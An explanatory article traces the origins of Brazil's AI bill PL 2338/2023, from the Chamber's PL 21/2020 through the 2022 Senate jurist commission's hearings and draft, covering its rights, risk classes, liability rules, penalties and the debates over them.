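# The origins of Brazil's AI bill PL 2338/2023, from the 2022 jurist commission to Carlos Viana's Senate committee

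## PL 21/2020, the bill the Chamber passed in 2021

PL 2338/2023 is the main bill on artificial intelligence (AI) in Brazil's Congress. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, filed it in 2023, and the Senate passed a revised version in December 2024. Much of its wording comes from a 2022 draft by a commission of legal experts, which the Senate had asked for a text to replace three older bills. The most advanced was PL 21/2020, a short law of principles that the other house, the Chamber of Deputies, had already passed.

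### How a bill moves, and who pays for harm

PL stands for *projeto de lei* (bill) and is followed by the bill's number and year. The house where a member files the bill votes first, and the other house then reviews it. The bill goes to the president for signature or veto if the second house accepts it unchanged; otherwise it returns to the first house, which decides on the amendments. In a Senate committee transcript, one speaker expected any text as complex as an AI law to return to the first house this way.

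In each house, a rapporteur (*relator*) studies the bill, writes the committee's opinion and proposes the text for the vote. That text may be a substitute (*substitutivo*), a full rewrite that keeps the old number, so criticism of "PL 21/2020" can refer to either of two quite different texts.

Much of the argument over the bill concerned liability, the duty to pay for damage. Under fault-based liability (*responsabilidade subjetiva*), the injured person has to prove that the defendant acted negligently or with intent. Under strict liability (*responsabilidade objetiva*), the injured person only has to show the harm and its cause, and the defendant pays even if it did nothing wrong. Under presumed fault, which lies between the two, the court assumes the defendant was at fault unless the defendant proves that it behaved properly. This choice can matter a lot with AI, because the evidence of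 fault is often in code, training data and design records that the injured person never sees.

### From Bismarck's text to Canziani's

Eduardo Bismarck, a deputy from the state of Ceará, filed the bill in February 2020. In his written justification, he said AI was already changing societies, economic sectors and work, and he cited the AI principles that Brazil and 41 other countries had endorsed in 2019 at the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. His version had 16 articles. According to Salomão, Leme and colleagues' *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial*, a technical note from a research group at the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a Brazilian university and think tank, the articles contained principles, rights for the people concerned, duties for those who develop or run AI systems, and guidelines for government, which took up six articles.

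On 6 July 2021 the Chamber took up a request to treat the bill as urgent, according to its session record, *Sessão Deliberativa Extraordinária (Virtual) de 06/07/2021*. The request succeeded, which let the bill skip the usual committee votes and go straight to the full house, where the rapporteur gives the committee's opinion aloud. At a public hearing that same week, both researchers and industry bodies urged Congress to be careful, according to ABES, the association of Brazilian software companies.

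The rapporteur, Luísa Canziani, a deputy from Paraná, presented a substitute text on 28 September 2021, and the Chamber voted the next day. The record of that sitting, *Sessão Deliberativa Extraordinária (Virtual) de 29/09/2021*, shows that she delivered her opinion on the floor while the Workers' Party (PT) was still trying to postpone the debate. The PT then dropped its delaying motions and supported the bill. The law firm TozziniFreire reports a vote of 413 to 15 in *House of Representatives approves the Brazilian "Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence"* (2021).

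Only one party, the left-wing PSOL, opposed the text. Its deputy Talíria Petrone objected that the Chamber had held too little discussion and too few hearings, the news outlet Congresso em Foco reported. Deputies also rejected two amendments. One, from the PT, would have required an impact study, open to the public, before anyone developed a high-risk AI project. Congresso em Foco reported that the other concerned user participation as a guard against discrimination, while TozziniFreire described it as concerning diversity measures in public administration.

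The first amendment would have restored part of what the rewrite had removed. TozziniFreire noted that earlier versions had allowed federal, state and city authorities to request impact reports covering a system's life cycle and the safeguards at each stage. Canziani's text had neither this mechanism nor the earlier versions' separate article of duties.

### The ten articles

The text that the Câmara dos Deputados (the Chamber) sent to the Senate is dated 30 September 2021 and has ten articles. Article 2 defines an AI system as a computational process that works from objectives set by humans, can learn to perceive, interpret and interact with its surroundings, and produces predictions, recommendations, classifications or decisions. The definition covers machine learning, systems based on logic or knowledge, and statistical methods. A closing paragraph excludes automation that only follows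 preset parameters and cannot learn.

That paragraph is hard to reconcile with the list above it, because many logic-based systems do not learn. Sarlet, Corrêa and Oliveira, three scholars linked to the Catholic university PUCRS, pointed this out in *Contribuições escritas* (2022), their note to the jurist commission on the three bills. Read literally, the exclusion would put IBM's chess computer Deep Blue and some autonomous weapons outside the law's scope.

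Articles 3 to 5 set out the bill's aims, foundations and principles. The aims are mostly economic: competitiveness, productivity, a place for Brazil in global value chains, better public services, research, and environmental protection. The fifteen foundations include free enterprise and freedom of business models, as well as human rights and non-discrimination. Another is self-regulation through codes of conduct, which could count as a sign of compliance.

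The eight principles come closest to obligations, but several have soft wording. Non-discrimination means mitigating "the possibility" of discriminatory use. Neutrality is a "recommendation" that developers and operators look for bias and reduce it. Safety measures have to be reasonable, available at the time and economically viable. The transparency principle is firmer, since it is phrased as a right to information in three situations:

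- people who are communicating directly with an AI system, such as a chatbot, may know that they are;
- they may know which person or company operates the system;
- where there is a relevant risk to fundamental rights, they may know the general criteria by which the system works, subject to trade secrets.

Another principle would have let developers train AI on copyrighted works, provided this did not affect the owner's normal exploitation of the work.

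Article 6 addresses the state and restricts regulators more than those they regulate. Public bodies should make specific rules for AI only when "absolutely necessary" to secure compliance with existing law. Before making such rules, they should hold a public consultation and carry out a regulatory impact analysis. They should also weigh a system's concrete risks against its benefits and against the risks of similar systems without AI. Where they find high risk, they may ask for information about safety measures, again subject to trade secrets. The bill does not list high-risk uses or ban any.

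Article 7 covers the promotion of AI through investment, training, teaching methods, and regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out products under relaxed rules. Article 8 would have existing sector agencies, each in its own field, monitor risk management, set rights and duties, and recognise self-regulatory bodies. Article 9 reserves the subject for federal law, which would keep states and cities from writing their own rules, and article 10 brings the law into force after 90 days. The bill's ten articles create no central AI authority and contain no penalties.

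### Fault as the default

Under article 6, item VI, norms on the liability of those who develop and operate AI systems should follow fault-based liability unless the law provides otherwise ("salvo disposição legal em contrário, pautar-se na responsabilidade subjetiva"). They should also take into account how far each party actually took part, which harms the norms are meant to prevent, and how a party can show that it made reasonable efforts in line with international standards and market practice.

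This is formally an instruction to whoever writes the later rules, but it would still have made fault the starting point for liability. Two paragraphs then make exceptions. In consumer relations, the responsible party is liable regardless of fault ("independentemente de culpa"), in keeping with the Consumer Defence Code of 1990, but only up to its actual share in the harmful event. Public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, are liable for damage their agents cause and can recover the money from an individual who acted with intent or negligence.

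A shopper who loses money because of a shop's faulty AI system would not need to prove that anyone was careless. But a job applicant wrongly rejected by a company's screening software would normally have to prove fault in the software's design or use, because the applicant is not a consumer of that company.

### The case for a light law

On the floor, Canziani defended her text as a selection of the best foreign experience. She told the Chamber she had taken risk-based management from the European Union and concepts of AI from the OECD. Congresso em Foco quoted her as saying that without approval that day, "estaríamos inibindo investimentos" (we would be inhibiting investment).

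Fifteen business associations signed ABES's *Manifesto Multissetorial em Defesa do Marco Legal para a Inteligência Artificial* (2021) in support of the substitute. They argued that a model borrowed from data protection law would fit AI badly, because AI would reach nearly every sector, from oil prospecting to farming, and many of its uses involve no personal data. They also argued that the real risks were still poorly understood, so Congress should pass principles first, without prohibitions in advance, and leave the detail to sector regulators who could watch concrete uses. In their view, Brazil needed neither a new authority nor specific sanctions, because constitutional and ordinary law already protected individual rights and public money was short.

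This argument has some merit, because a regulator can act under consumer or data protection law when an AI system breaks it. The argument is weaker for obligations that existed only in PL 21/2020. If an employer failed to tell job applicants that they were talking to a chatbot, the bill specified no consequence, and it is not obvious which existing law would provide one.

### The objections, and which text they concern

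The FGV note and a technical note by Data Privacy Brasil, a data protection research and training organisation, date from 2021 and address Bismarck's first version. The objections from PUCRS and from IRIS, an internet research institute, came after the vote and concern Canziani's text.

Salomão and colleagues concluded that the bill was binding law rather than a recommendation, because it placed duties on public and private parties and Bismarck's own justification called them mandatory. Yet it set no penalty for breaking them. For contrast, they cited the European Commission's draft AI regulation, which proposed fines of up to €30 million or 6 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. They also thought urgency was incompatible with the debate the subject needed, and asked for new consultations and a working group. After the bill passed, Bismarck thanked one of the note's nine researchers,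 the federal judge Caroline Tauk, from the floor.

Data Privacy Brasil found the bill's first version too heavy on principles and too light on enforceable rules. It wanted to combine principles with command and control, which it thought had also proved insufficient on its own. The principles would include precaution and prevention, and human rights impact reports would help put them into practice. Bruno Bioni, the organization's founder, had spoken at a Chamber hearing on the bill and later sat on the jurist commission.

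Canziani's rewrite did not address these complaints. Like the original, it had no penalties, and it had fewer explicit duties. In slides for the Senate, *Inteligência artificial e regulação*, IRIS researcher Paulo Rená listed several defects: low normative force, the lack of any method of oversight or impact analysis, and the Chamber's limited openness to outside participation.

Both versions of the bill drew criticism on transparency. Salomão and colleagues asked for the first version's principles on transparency and explainability, the ability to account for a system's output, to be better drafted. Sarlet and colleagues criticized the trade-secret exception in the version passed. They argued that where a system poses a relevant risk to fundamental rights, secrecy should give way to an external audit under a confidentiality agreement. They also noted that the bill left "relevant risk" undefined,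 and they wanted people to be told of security incidents and failures in systems they use. IRIS also addressed transparency and explainability in its written contribution to the jurists, *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial* (2022), by Silva, Rodrigues and colleagues.

The sharpest disagreement was over liability. The FGV group had found responsibilities unclear in the first version and suggested a model graded by risk. Sarlet and colleagues objected to the passed text's explicit preference for fault-based liability. They accepted that companies have more reason to govern their systems well if good conduct protects them in court, but argued that opaque algorithms or trade secrets can make fault impossible to prove, leaving the injured person with nothing. They proposed keeping fault-based liability where neither obstacle exists. Where either does, any specific law on the matter would apply,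 or strict liability if there were none. Rená called the regime inconsistent and harmful.

The PUCRS proposal seems the better answer to the problem of evidence, because it ties the liability rule to what a victim can find out. Its drawback is that most commercial AI involves some trade secret, so strict liability could become the ordinary rule outside consumer law as well.

These scholars found the bill far broader and more detailed than the two Senate bills they compared it with, and used it as the base for their suggested text.

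PL 21/2020 reached the Senate on 3 February 2022, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. Two senators had already proposed AI bills there. Styvenson Valentim's PL 5.051/2019 would have limited AI to assisting human decisions and made a system's "supervisor" liable for damage, according to a summary by Eduardo Gomes (2024), later rapporteur of the Senate's AI committee. Sarlet and colleagues complained that nobody could tell who the supervisor was. Veneziano Vital do Rêgo's PL 872/2021 set out aims for AI and general requirements such as traceable decisions and tools for human intervention. The Senate's president had a commission of jurists draft a single substitute for all three bills, according to the commission's *Relatório Final*. The Senate shelved the three bills in December 2024 when it passed PL 2338/2023.

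## The jurist commission of 2022 and how it worked

Two weeks after PL 21/2020 reached the Senate, Rodrigo Pacheco created the commission of jurists, a group of outside experts. He did so through Act no. 4 of 17 February 2022, according to the Federal Senate's procedural record (Senado Federal, 2022). The commission could only advise, so senators would still have to take up its draft and vote on it.

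### Why the Senate turned to jurists

Pacheco had flu when the commission first met on 30 March, so Eduardo Gomes, then the Senate's rapporteur for the three bills, read out his message. Senado Federal's *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022) records it. Pacheco wanted Congress to work out who is legally responsible when AI causes or mediates an event, and how to counter the racist potential of algorithms such as facial recognition. Specialists from universities, legal practice and public service would help senators judge the bills on a more technical basis.

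The commission also slowed the debate. The Chamber had held only three hearings before it passed PL 21/2020 under urgency (García and Venturini, *Participação Cidadã e Regulação da Inteligência Artificial*, 2024). Bruno Bioni, a member of the commission, later thanked Pacheco and Gomes for giving the discussion a pace that matched its complexity. Laura Schertel Mendes, the rapporteur, called the two senators the commission's originators ("idealizadores"). Another member, Fabrício da Mota Alves, said the commission had originated with Danilo Doneda, a data protection scholar who was also a member.

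The chair, Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, told the first meeting that Eduardo Bismarck's bill had already taken Brazil past the question of whether to regulate AI. Bismarck, who attended the meeting, explained that he had deliberately limited the bill to principles, hoping to encourage patents and university research. He offered the commission the Chamber's reports on its debates.

### The members and an early objection

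Cueva is a judge of the Superior Tribunal de Justiça, Brazil's highest court for non-constitutional federal law. Mendes is a data protection scholar and law professor at the University of Brasília. Sixteen other members served with them, according to the Senado Federal's *Ata da 11ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas* (2022).

Data protection was well represented. Doneda had helped draft the general data protection law (LGPD), and Bioni had founded Data Privacy Brasil. Miriam Wimmer came from the national data protection authority, and Mota Alves sat with Doneda on the national privacy council. Claudia Lima Marques represented consumer protection, and Juliano Maranhão had lectured on AI and law since the 1990s. At the first meeting, Filipe Medon focused on liability, Clara Iglesias Keller on enforceable rights, and Mariana Valente on the state's use of AI and copyright in datasets. Victor Marcel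 Pinheiro and Frederico D'Almeida worked for the Senate. The other members were Ana Frazão, Wederson Siqueira, Thiago Sombra, Georges Abboud and Estela Aranha.

Six days after Pacheco's act, Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of 51 digital rights groups and academic organisations, objected to this membership in an open letter, *Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. The coalition welcomed the commission but noted that it had no Black or Indigenous jurists and did not reflect Brazil's regions or the people AI affects. It also argued that problems such as opaque algorithms and levels of risk required computer scientists, philosophers and social scientists as well as lawyers. The signatories included Data Privacy Brasil's research association.

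The coalition asked Pacheco to appoint more members. That request seems to have failed, since Cueva read out the same sixteen names in March and in December. The coalition also asked the commission for hearings with gender and racial parity and for thematic groups including specialists from other fields.

The members responded by consulting widely. Maranhão told the first meeting that AI was an interdisciplinary subject and that the hearings would let the commission learn from engineers, computer scientists and social scientists. Sombra said the hearings would protect members from their own biases.

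### Hearings, submissions and drafting groups

The commission's work plan had three stages, two of them for gathering views, and set 12 August as the finishing date. Members proposed speakers for twelve hearing panels, held on 28 and 29 April and 12 and 13 May. The first day covered what to regulate and how. Later panels covered economic benefits, experience in specific sectors, risk, discrimination, transparency, liability, supervision and tools for innovation.

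The commission extended its deadline for written submissions to 10 June. The minutes of the final meeting give a total of 102 submissions, while Gomes (2024), in *Parecer*, his opinion for the later AI committee, gives 103. On 18 May the commission set up five drafting groups, each with a member as coordinator:

- concepts, foundations and principles;
- rights and governance rules;
- risk categories and algorithmic impact assessment;
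- measures to encourage innovation;
- supervision and enforcement.

Each group then proposed chapters of the draft. An international seminar followed on 9 and 10 June, with seven panels on regulation abroad. The commission needed more time than its August deadline allowed, and on 14 July it received another 120 days.

Gomes reports 54 speakers at the hearings and 24 at the seminar. García and Venturini, who work for the digital rights organisation Derechos Digitales, counted 61 and 26 from the Senate's published lists. They also sorted the participants by sector. A person with two affiliations can appear twice in the table, so some columns add up to slightly more than the number of speakers or submissions.

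| Sector | Hearings | Seminar | Written submissions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Academia | 26 | 11 | 13 |
| Private sector | 19 | 5 | 37 |
| Civil society | 13 | 6 | 19 |
| Government | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Individuals | – | – | 30 |

Companies had no seat of their own on the commission, but business sent 37 written submissions, more than any other group, 32 of them through trade associations. Banks, insurers, software firms and large technology companies all took part. No trade union or other workers' group sent a submission, with the possible exception of an association of Black women jurists, which could be counted as a professional body.

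The hearings only partly achieved the mix of disciplines and regions that the coalition wanted. Most of the academics came from law. Of the 50 speakers from Brazilian institutions, 40 came from São Paulo, Brasília or Rio de Janeiro, and one from the Amazon region. On 29 April the chair announced the data scientist Joamila Brito, of the PretaLab network, and Mariah Rafaela Silva, a researcher with the project O Panóptico, but neither appears in the list of participants in Senado Federal's *Ata da 3ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022).

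Gomes wrote that the panels had represented multiple racial and gender identities. García and Venturini could not check this because the Senate had published no figures on race or gender, but they could check where the seminar speakers came from. Half were from the United States and eleven from Europe, with one from elsewhere in Latin America, one from Africa and none from Asia. This is hard to reconcile with Bioni's remark at the last meeting that the commission had brought together the global north and south on an equal footing.

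García and Venturini did see one sign that the commission's organisers wanted to listen. Officials had made up 42 per cent of those present at a 2021 meeting on the federal government's AI strategy, but government accounted for under 8 per cent across the commission's hearings, seminar and submissions combined.

### What the speakers disagreed about

On 18 May Mendes summed up the hearings, as recorded in Senado Federal's *Ata da 6ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). She found broad agreement that Brazil needed rules, that these should vary with the use and its risk, and that principles alone would not be enough. Speakers also wanted concrete duties and procedures, which was already a move away from PL 21/2020. They agreed less on what those duties should be.

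Gustavo Xavier de Camargo, who spoke for the technology industry association P&D Brasil, wanted the law to judge risk by a system's specific purpose. He repeated an earlier speaker's example that a self-driving machine sowing seed on a farm poses a very different risk from a self-driving car on a public road. He feared that heavy duties on low-risk industrial uses would make useful technology unviable. Maria Cecília Oliveira Gomes, of Data Privacy Brasil, complained that none of the three bills set out a procedure for assessing risk.

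The commission's draft drew on both. It listed high-risk uses by purpose and included autonomous vehicles only where they could endanger people. It would also require suppliers to carry out a preliminary risk assessment before putting a system on the market.

Liability divided the speakers more sharply. Experts at the hearings firmly criticised the fault-based rule in PL 21/2020, but some questioned whether AI needed a special regime at all. Professor Dora Kaufman pointed to a European Parliament proposal that combined strict liability for high-risk uses with presumed fault for everything else. Camargo also cited the European Parliament and wanted liability to follow risk, but he described the rule for low-risk systems simply as fault-based. The commission adopted the combination Kaufman had described, so industry got liability graded by risk but not the easier rule for lower-risk systems.

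Facial recognition is the clearest case of the commission proposing weaker limits than its speakers had suggested. Valente had raised the possibility of a ban on its use in policing at the first meeting. According to Mendes's summary, the speakers on the risk panel agreed that some uses should or could be banned, and her examples were facial recognition for public security and machines that decide on life or death. The panel included Oliveira Gomes and André Lucas Fernandes of IP.rec, a research institute in Recife. The draft instead required a specific federal law before real-time biometric identification could be used in public security. That would keep the technology out of use until Congress acted, but leave Congress free to allow it. When she presented the draft in December, Mendes gave no reason for preferring this to a ban.

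Speakers also argued over whether a central agency or the existing sector regulators should enforce the law. Camargo proposed a central body to set basic rules and coordinate the sector agencies, and he wanted the law itself to establish this arrangement. The commission agreed that a central authority was needed, partly because someone would have to receive impact reports and update the high-risk list, but it let the executive branch choose that authority.

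The draft also included some requests made in writing. Silva and colleagues, for example, had asked that people be able to learn the reasons for an automated decision and contest it, and the draft contained both rights. At the first meeting, Keller had made a similar point about contesting decisions, so the submission may have reinforced a view the commission already held.

### The vote and the claim of an average

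At the commission's first meeting, Frazão expected members to agree on principles but differ over how to achieve them. The commission voted on 1 December. Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022) show that Cueva invited comments before the vote and nobody made any. Mendes then stressed that the text was unanimous and said she thought nobody had even imagined they would manage it.

The commission's members probably disagreed, but not in public. Cueva said at the final meeting that members had voiced their opinions intensely in internal meetings and very little in public ones, and Marques said much the same. The public could not read the text when the commission approved it, because Cueva withheld it until the formal delivery. The transcripts therefore do not show who conceded what, but Cueva said the final report justified all the political and technical choices.

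In his opening remarks on the day of the vote, he said the text reflected the consensus, or at least "a média das opiniões" (the average of the opinions), gathered in the hearings, the seminar and academic work. Later that day he said it perhaps reflected an average opinion of the members. That is a narrower claim, covering only the eighteen people the Senate had chosen rather than a wide range of Brazilian and foreign views.

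The claim about the members is plausible, given the unanimous vote. The wider claim fits liability and risk fairly well, because the draft is close to proposals that named speakers had made, but it fits facial recognition poorly. Any average of views also depends on who took part. The commission chose the speakers, and written submissions favoured organisations with the staff and money to prepare them.

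After the vote, Maranhão explained that the commission had concentrated on relations between suppliers, operators, users and the people affected, in line with international practice. It had left AI's effects on employment and the environment, as well as public investment, for later debate. Unions might have pressed the commission to keep employment in, but none had sent a submission.

Doneda missed the vote because of illness. He died on 4 December, according to the law school IDP's *Bill is presented to regulate Artificial Intelligence in Brazil*, and the commission published its report in his honour. Bioni told the final meeting that Doneda's insistence on keeping the human being at the centre was the core of the proposal.

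The commission delivered its report to Pacheco at that meeting, on 6 December. The report ran to more than 900 pages and included a draft law of just over 40 articles. Two days later the Senate sent the report for publication in its official gazette and ordered it attached to the three bills. Sombra called the draft a starting point and expected Congress to debate and change it.

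## What the jurists' draft would have required

The draft law in the commission's final report has 45 articles, compared with ten in PL 21/2020, and would have taken effect after a year instead of 90 days. In their covering statement, the jurists said they wanted to protect people whom AI already affects, such as applicants for credit or public benefits, and to give innovators legal certainty.

When Mendes presented the text on 1 December 2022, she described three pillars: rights for people affected by AI systems, risk classes for the systems, and governance duties, such as testing and record-keeping, for those who develop or use them.

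### Definitions

Article 4 defines an AI system as a computer system with some degree of autonomy, designed to infer how to reach given objectives through machine learning, logic or knowledge representation. The system's purpose is to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions that can influence a real or virtual environment. The jurists dropped PL 21/2020's exclusion of systems that cannot learn. Their definition, which the commission voted on the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT, does not name generated text or images among the outputs.

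The draft's duties fall on suppliers and operators. A supplier develops a system, or commissions one, to sell it or to use it in a service under its own name. An operator uses a system in its own name or for its own benefit, unless the use is personal and non-professional. According to Senado Federal's transcript, Mendes said some foreign texts call the operator the "user". The commission avoided that word because Brazilians take *usuário* to mean the consumer or end user. A bank that scores loan applicants with software it bought is therefore an operator, and each applicant is an affected person with rights against both the bank and the software company.

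### Rights whatever the risk class

Before signing a contract or using an AI system, people would receive a general description of the system, the kinds of decisions it makes and the possible consequences for them. They would also learn who operates it, what role humans play and which categories of personal data it uses.

People affected by an AI system's decision could ask for an explanation of it, including the main factors behind it and the source of the data. The explanation would have to be free, understandable and provided within 15 days, extendable once by another 15. Unlike the transparency principle in PL 21/2020, this article has no exception for trade secrets.

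Other rights apply when a decision has relevant legal effects or significantly affects someone's interests. The affected person can contest the decision and ask for human review. Grounds for contesting include unsuitable data and statistically unreliable methods. An operator that proves human review impossible must offer an effective alternative. If a decision is hard to reverse or could endanger life, a human must make the final determination.

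Article 12 also prohibits systems that may discriminate directly or indirectly. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion disadvantages a particular group without a reasonable and legitimate justification. A hiring filter based on postcode could be an example.

### Banned and high-risk uses

Each supplier would classify its own system in a preliminary assessment before putting it on the market. Mendes called this simple, because the supplier only had to check whether the use appeared on the draft's high-risk list. The competent authority could reclassify the system, and a fraudulent, incomplete or untrue assessment could bring penalties.

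The draft bans three uses as excessive risk:

- subliminal techniques that lead people to behave in ways harmful to their health or safety, or contrary to the law's foundations;
- the exploitation of a group's vulnerabilities, such as age or disability, to the same end;
- universal scores that public bodies give people for their social behaviour or personality, where these illegitimately or disproportionately decide access to goods, services or public policies.

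A separate article would have let police use continuous remote biometric identification, such as real-time facial recognition, in publicly accessible spaces only under a specific federal law and with a judge's authorisation linked to an individual criminal case. Police could use it only to prosecute crimes with a maximum prison sentence above two years, find victims or missing people, or deal with crimes in progress. The article's wording does not seem to cover searches of stored footage or a shop's own cameras. Those would count as high-risk biometric identification, which the draft allows.

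The high-risk list has fourteen items. In condensed form, they cover:

- education, recruitment and the management of workers, credit scoring, and access to essential services;
- health care, emergency dispatch, the safety of critical infrastructure, and autonomous vehicles that could endanger people;
- biometric identification, migration and border control;
- the courts, criminal investigation and public security, the search for crime patterns in large datasets, and investigations by administrative authorities.

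Mendes said the list was meant to be exhaustive, so that companies would know which rules applied to them. The authority, an agency chosen by the executive, could still have added high-risk or banned uses without a new vote in Congress. Each added use had to meet at least one of nine criteria, such as large scale, irreversible harm, effects on a vulnerable group or low transparency. The authority would first have had to consult the public and any sector regulator, and analyse the regulatory impact.

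### Duties of suppliers, operators and the state

Some governance duties apply to every system: transparency, information security, measures against discriminatory bias, and compliance with data protection law. High-risk systems also require technical documentation, automatic logs, reliability tests, an inclusive development team and technical means of explaining results. The people who supervise a high-risk system must be able to override its output or stop it.

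The draft would also have required an algorithmic impact assessment for high-risk systems. A qualified, functionally independent team would prepare it, identify and reduce the risks, and monitor those that remained. The team would record the system's benefits, the likelihood and severity of harm, the test results and the remaining risk. If the harm could be irreversible, the team would have to consider even incomplete or speculative evidence. Suppliers and operators would send the assessment to the authority and update it throughout the system's life. A public database would hold the conclusions, apart from trade secrets.

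Mendes said the commission had debated a chapter on the state but settled for a single article of extra duties. Before using a high-risk system, a public body would have to hold a public consultation and hearing. It would also have to log who used the system and for what purpose, and publish its preliminary assessments of AI systems, whatever their risk class. If it could not remove or substantially reduce the risks found in the impact assessment, it would have to stop using the system.

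Suppliers and operators would also have had to report serious incidents, including threats to life, interruptions of critical infrastructure and grave violations of fundamental rights. The draft required reports within a "reasonable" time and left the authority to set the deadline.

### Supervision, penalties and exceptions for innovation

The jurists proposed penalties, which PL 21/2020 had lacked: warnings, publication of the offence, suspension of a system, bans on the use of particular databases, and fines. A company could be fined up to 2 per cent of its group's Brazilian turnover, to a maximum of R$50 million per infringement, the same limits as in the data protection law. Anyone who supplied or used a banned system would receive at least a fine, and a company would also face suspension of its activities.

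The draft let the executive branch choose the authority and did not guarantee the authority's independence from it. Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023) objected to this in a technical note for Coalizão Direitos na Rede on PL 2338/2023 as filed, which kept the provision. They argued that the authority needed its own budget and protected directors because it would also supervise other parts of government.

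The authority could authorise regulatory sandboxes. Applicants would need to describe the innovation, its expected benefits and a plan for ending the trial, and they would remain liable for any harm to third parties.

A separate exception allows research institutions, news organisations, museums, archives and libraries to mine copyrighted works for AI. They may not simply reproduce the works, compete with their normal exploitation or unjustifiably harm the owners' economic interests. Others may mine works for "analytical" purposes under the same conditions if they have lawful access and do not communicate the works to the public. Whether a company could use this provision to train a commercial text or image generator is unclear. The jurists excluded mining for "expressive" purposes in their covering statement but left that phrase out of the article.

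### Liability

Article 27 requires suppliers and operators to fully repair the harm they cause, however autonomous the system is. They are strictly liable for damage caused by high-risk and excessive-risk systems, in proportion to their part in it. For all other systems, their fault is presumed.

Even under strict liability, defendants do not have to pay damages if they prove that they did not market, use or profit from the system, or that the victim, a third party or an unforeseeable outside event was the sole cause of the harm.

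The jurists' draft would have kept consumer cases under the Consumer Defence Code. Mendes told the commission that the Chamber's bill had done the same. However, the Chamber's bill limited each company's liability to its own share. The jurists left the Code's joint liability intact, so a consumer could claim the full amount from one company without working out its share.

### The job applicant under both texts

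Suppose a company buys CV-screening software that rejects a qualified applicant. Under the draft, the software firm is the supplier and the employer is the operator. The draft lists recruitment as high-risk, so both have the heavier duties.

| | PL 21/2020 | Jurists' draft |
|---|---|---|
| Before applying | The applicant may learn who operates the system | The applicant learns about the automated screening, the data it uses and the role of humans |
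| After rejection | General criteria, if there is a relevant risk to fundamental rights and subject to trade secrets | An explanation of this decision, a right to contest it and human review |
| Duties of the two firms | Broad principles | Tests, logs, measures against bias and an impact assessment |
| Compensation | The applicant normally has to prove fault | The applicant has to prove harm and its cause, but not fault |
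| Penalty for a breach | None in the bill | From a warning to a fine or suspension |

The chatbot notice in PL 21/2020 would not help this applicant, who never communicates with the software. The data protection law already let people request a review of fully automated decisions, but it did not require a human to do the review. The draft would have required a human reviewer and extended the right to decisions in which the software played only a part.

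If the explanation showed that the software marked down graduates of certain schools, the applicant could challenge the criterion as indirectly discriminatory. Winning compensation might still be hard, because the applicant would have to link a loss to the software and might not be able to show that a fair process would have led to a job. The court would also have to divide responsibility between the employer and the software firm, since each would be liable only for its share of the harm.

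The draft would have required the two firms to look for problems before anyone applied, whereas PL 21/2020 mostly left it to the applicant to discover a problem and sue.

### What came from the EU proposal

Palhares and Villela (2023), in *Proposta de regulação da Inteligência Artificial é apresentada ao Senado Federal*, noted that the commission's report, like the Chamber's bill, PL 21/2020, drew on recommendations from the OECD. The draft's risk chapters draw more on the AI regulation that the European Commission proposed in April 2021, which became the EU's AI Act.

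The draft's three bans and most of its high-risk list closely follow the European Commission's text. Its list of what human supervisors must be able to do matches the European one almost point by point, and its rule that sandbox participants remain liable is nearly the same. The European Commission had also proposed letting police use live facial recognition only for listed purposes and under national law. Its exceptions were narrower in one respect, because they covered serious crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years, while the jurists' threshold was more than two.

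The jurists added most of the chapter on rights themselves. The European Commission's AI Act proposal required companies to tell people in certain situations that they were dealing with AI, but it gave people no general right to an explanation or human review and contained no liability rules. Azevedo and colleagues compared the jurists' liability scheme to a European Parliament resolution of May 2022.

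The jurists' draft would have required published impact assessments instead of the European system of conformity assessment and CE marking, under which providers certify high-risk products before sale. Its maximum fine was also far lower than the European one.

In the covering statement, the jurists denied that they had simply transplanted foreign law and pointed to racism as a central feature of Brazilian inequality. They took their definitions of discrimination from the Inter-American Convention against Racism, which has constitutional rank in Brazil. Their denial is convincing for the chapter on rights, but much less so for the provisions on banned and high-risk uses.

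### Objections from industry and the audit court

Most of the detailed criticism came after Pacheco filed PL 2338/2023. It is still relevant to the jurists' draft because, according to a later committee opinion published by Senado Federal, the bill largely reused the draft's text.

In November 2023, an industry coalition that included ABES argued in its *Carta Aberta da Coalizão pela Inovação & Responsabilidade em Inteligência Artificial* that the liability rules and sanctions would make Brazil's law one of the most restrictive in the world and drive away research. Azevedo and colleagues criticised the same liability chapter for doing too little. They wrote that presumed fault still made fault the general rule, even though Brazil's Civil Code already imposes strict liability for inherently risky activities. They also feared that victims would struggle to establish each company's share of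 responsibility.

The letter gave no estimate of what compliance would cost. Consumer law already made companies strictly liable for much of what they sold, so the new liability rules would have mattered most in other areas, such as recruitment. The cost argument is stronger for the governance duties. The Commission's proposal put most of the burden on the developer, but the draft gave suppliers and operators largely the same duties. A small firm using recruitment software it had bought would have had to help document, test and assess it. The draft allowed, but did not require, the authority to ease the requirements for small companies and startups.

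When Cueva delivered the jurists' report, he called it a balance meant to regulate without suffocating ("regule sem sufocar"), according to Senado Federal's *Discurso Comissão de Juristas* (2022). The covering statement rejected any trade-off between rights and innovation. It pointed to sandboxes and codes of good practice, which could count in a company's favour when the authority set a penalty. The industry coalition asked for a regulatory impact analysis, which might have tested that claim.

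The coalition also thought the bill came too early. It wanted the Senate to wait for international technical standards and the G7's work on AI, and noted that generative AI had reached the Brazilian public only a month before the jurists reported. The criticism is fair, because the draft has one short provision on general-purpose systems and none on generated content. The power to update the risk lists would have helped with new uses, but it could not have added the missing duties for developers of general-purpose systems.

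The coalition preferred sector-specific rules and gave civil aviation as an example. The aviation regulator had issued 4,098 resolutions and ordinances since 2006, and the coalition doubted that a central agency could do the regulator's job better. The draft kept the sector regulators but made the new authority the central body for applying the law.

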